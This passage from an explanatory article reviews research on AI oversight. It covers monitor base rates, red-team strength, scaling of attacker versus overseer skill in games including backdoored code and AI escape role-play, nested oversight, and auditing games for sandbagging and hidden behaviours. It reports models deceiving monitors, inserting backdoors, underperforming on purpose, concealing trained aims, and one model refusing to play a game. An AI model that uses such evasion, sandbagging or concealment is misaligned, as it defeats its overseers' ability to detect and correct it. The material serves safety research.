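| Flags half at random | 50 | 49,950 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Monitor A | 90 | 999 | 99.0% | 0.945 |
| Monitor B | 50 | 0 | 99.95% | 0.75 |

Monitor A is less accurate than doing nothing, although it stops nine attacks in ten. Most of its alarms are also false. If a share $\pi$ of actions are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

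$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

which is 8.3% for Monitor A, or about one alarm in twelve.

The area under the curve can be misleading too. Suppose people have time to review only 100 actions, and Monitor A cannot rank its alarms. They would find about eight attacks by reviewing 100 of its 1,089 alarms. With Monitor B, which has a much smaller area under the curve, they would find 50. The same problem could affect the method in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which uses a lie detector to pick out suspicious responses while developers label training data. If lies are rare, most of the responses it picks out could be honest.

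The odds also depend on what counts as winning. If one successful attack would be a disaster, a blue team with a 90% detection rate has only a 35% chance of stopping all of ten independent attacks. If one alarm is enough to shut the attacking system down for good, even a 10% detection rate gives the blue team an 88% chance of catching that system within 20 independent attacks.

### Why the red team has to be strong

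A detection rate applies only to the attacks the red team tried, and a more capable system might find better ones. An evaluation can therefore support a claim that a system is safe only if the red team is at least as good at attacking as that system. If the red team is better, the estimate is conservative.

Suppose the blue team stops the red team 90% of the time, which is a lead of 382 Elo points. The blue team would stop a system 200 points better than the red team 74% of the time, and one 400 points better 47% of the time. The evaluation result would be 90% whichever system the blue team later faced, so a weak red team would give false assurance, as a weak deceiver does in a prover-verifier game.

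A fair test also requires the red team to try to win. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play one of the games that Engels and colleagues ran, so they left the model out. A model that agreed to play but held back would be harder to notice, and would make the blue team look better than it was.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run by the UK AI Security Institute and others, that suggests how much the red team's effort matters. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some benign and some "sandbagging", or performing below their real ability on tests. A blue team of the same size had to tell them apart. In a trial game, the red team made only a token effort, and simple methods mostly worked, although the blue team missed one sandbagging model. In the final game, the red team tried hard, and the blue team classified only one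 model in five correctly, even though it had 160 person-hours instead of 40 and a wider choice of methods.

### Separate ratings for attack and oversight

Engels and colleagues studied how attackers and overseers improve as models become more capable. They had 15 language models play both an attacker, called Houdini, and an overseer, called Guard. They compared each model's Elo rating in each role with its Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general capability based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers.

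They expected skill in each role to have a floor, a rising stretch and a ceiling. A toddler who cannot make legal chess moves does not lose less often by becoming slightly cleverer, and perfect tic-tac-toe players, as mentioned earlier, have no room to improve. For a model with general rating $g$, the rating in a role is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

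where $E_1$ is the floor, $E_2$ is the ceiling, and the slope $\alpha$ is the number of points a model gains in the role for each point of general capability.

They checked this on a counting game in which two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the ratings showed all three stretches. The game also shows why equally capable players can have very unequal chances. The player who starts can force a win by saying 1 and then ending their next four turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21, so if both players are perfect, the one who starts always wins.

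Oversight can be lopsided in the same way, because attacking and overseeing are different jobs. If the overseer's line starts higher, two equally capable models do not have even odds, and if the lines have different slopes, the odds change as both models improve. Suppose that overseers gain 0.2 points for each point of general capability and attackers gain 1, and that an overseer leads an equally capable attacker by 200 points when both have a general rating of 1,100. (These numbers are invented.)

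| General rating of both models | Overseer's lead | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 200 | 76% |
| 1,350 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,600 | −200 | 24% |

The models in each row are equally capable. A good result at today's level of capability therefore may not last, even if developers always have an overseer as capable as the attacker.

### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to the ratings in four games.

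| Game | Attacker's rating as capability rises | Overseer's rating as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply from a low start | Rises slowly |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises |

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly killing them. Greater capability helped the villagers, who act as the overseers, more than it helped the killer. The researchers tested only this mix of players and warn that other mixes might scale differently.

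In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and both debaters are attackers, so a stronger attacker means two stronger debaters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the debaters' flat line therefore means that matched debaters became neither better nor worse at leading the judge to the wrong answer as they improved. The researchers saw similar trends on QuALITY and a set of logic problems. Khan and colleagues had found that judges became more accurate on QuALITY as debaters improved, so the two studies differ on whether better debaters help, but neither found that judges' accuracy fell towards chance. On BoolQ, a fourth set of questions, ratings were mostly flat for both judges and debaters.

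Backdoor Code is the most worrying of the four games. To win, the attacker's altered program had to pass its original tests, fail on an input the attacker chose, and avoid the overseer's suspicion. Overseers were well ahead among the models tested, and even the strongest attackers barely won more than half the time against the weakest overseers. But attacking skill rose faster with model capability than overseeing skill did, so Engels and colleagues warn that a future model could be better at attacking than at overseeing.

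The steep line is less alarming than it looks because it reflects how much better the more capable attackers were at producing altered programs that worked. Their working programs were no more likely to fool the overseer. If this explains the slope, the attackers' ratings should stop rising this way once nearly all their programs work. Current models are much better programmers and may have reached that point. The 2025 data cannot show whether they are also better at avoiding suspicion.

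Wargames is a role-play about an AI company. One model plays an AI system that wants to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides after five rounds whether the system escaped. Attackers of different ability used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. The narrator may also be part of the reason. It kept inventing the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. If the narrator tends to tell the same story whatever the players do, a clever plan has less chance of working.

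### Overseeing a more capable system

An overseer may have to supervise a system more capable than itself. One proposal, nested oversight, is to do this in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Splitting a large capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more places where oversight can fail. In one example from Engels and colleagues, the gap in general capability is 500 points and the slopes for both roles are 1. At equal capability, the overseer in that example would lead by 200 points and win 76% of the time.

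| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 50 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Two steps are best here, but they help only slightly. With many small steps, each one is nearly a contest between equals, and winning 70% of those is not enough. If the overseer's lead at equal capability were 600 points instead of 200, three steps would raise the chance of success from 64% to 79%. If the attacker has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is best. The success of nested oversight therefore depends heavily on which side wins at equal capability.

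Using the fitted lines and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. In the debate game, the two debaters are still evenly matched.

The debate figure is also not directly comparable with the rest. At 51.7%, it is only 1.7 points above chance, while the researchers say a random player almost never wins the other three games. An overseer that succeeds 10% of the time in those games could be gaining more from the contest than the debate judge, although a 10% success rate would still be useless as a safeguard.

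All four estimates extrapolate well beyond the data. The models that Engels and colleagues list have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so none was 400 points ahead of another. The estimates assume that the lines stay straight, with no ceiling on either side. They also assume that the steps are independent, but a model that had evaded its overseer might help the next one do the same.

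The games are also simple in other ways. The researchers told the attackers to deceive instead of training them to, which may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. A person would easily spot many of the altered programs, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like in an answer. The strongest model on the list was a version of GPT-4o, so the results are also weak evidence about the slopes for current models. The more durable result is that the four games had different slopes, so no single figure can describe oversight between equals.

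### Auditing a model with something to hide

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and others try to find it. The contest is rarely equal, even if the people or models on each side are equally capable, because the first team chooses what to hide and can practice against known detection methods.

Taylor and colleagues varied what the blue team was allowed to do. In the first phase of the final game, it could question the models, read transcripts of their tests and examine their internal activity, but not train them. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three benign ones. Calling all five models benign would have been right for three of them. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but got only two of the five right overall.

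The red team was partly responsible for the false alarms. In an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the red team could not build benign models as decoys. In this game it could, and it gave the decoys harmless quirks that looked suspicious. The blue team could not succeed by suspecting every model, because it also had to recognize the benign ones.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back, though a developer who only wants to know what a model can do does not need that proof. Taylor and colleagues caution that the method might work less well on models that underperform because of their own aims. They do not offer the detection rates as general estimates, because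 the study had only ten models across both games and a single blue team.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed many more trials. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the model not to admit it. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

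The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a helper model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that gave access to the model's internal workings helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or did harm on others. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often underused a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

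Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With its best tool, the auditor identified the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers had also used their stronger method of training models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the base model, Llama 3.3 70B, were the same throughout. Haiku is newer and generally more capable than Llama, so its failures cannot be explained by the audited model being more capable.

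Even 58.0% is generous, because all 56 models had something to hide and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark therefore measures detection but not false alarms. An auditor that names ten faults in every model would need another way to recognise a model with none.
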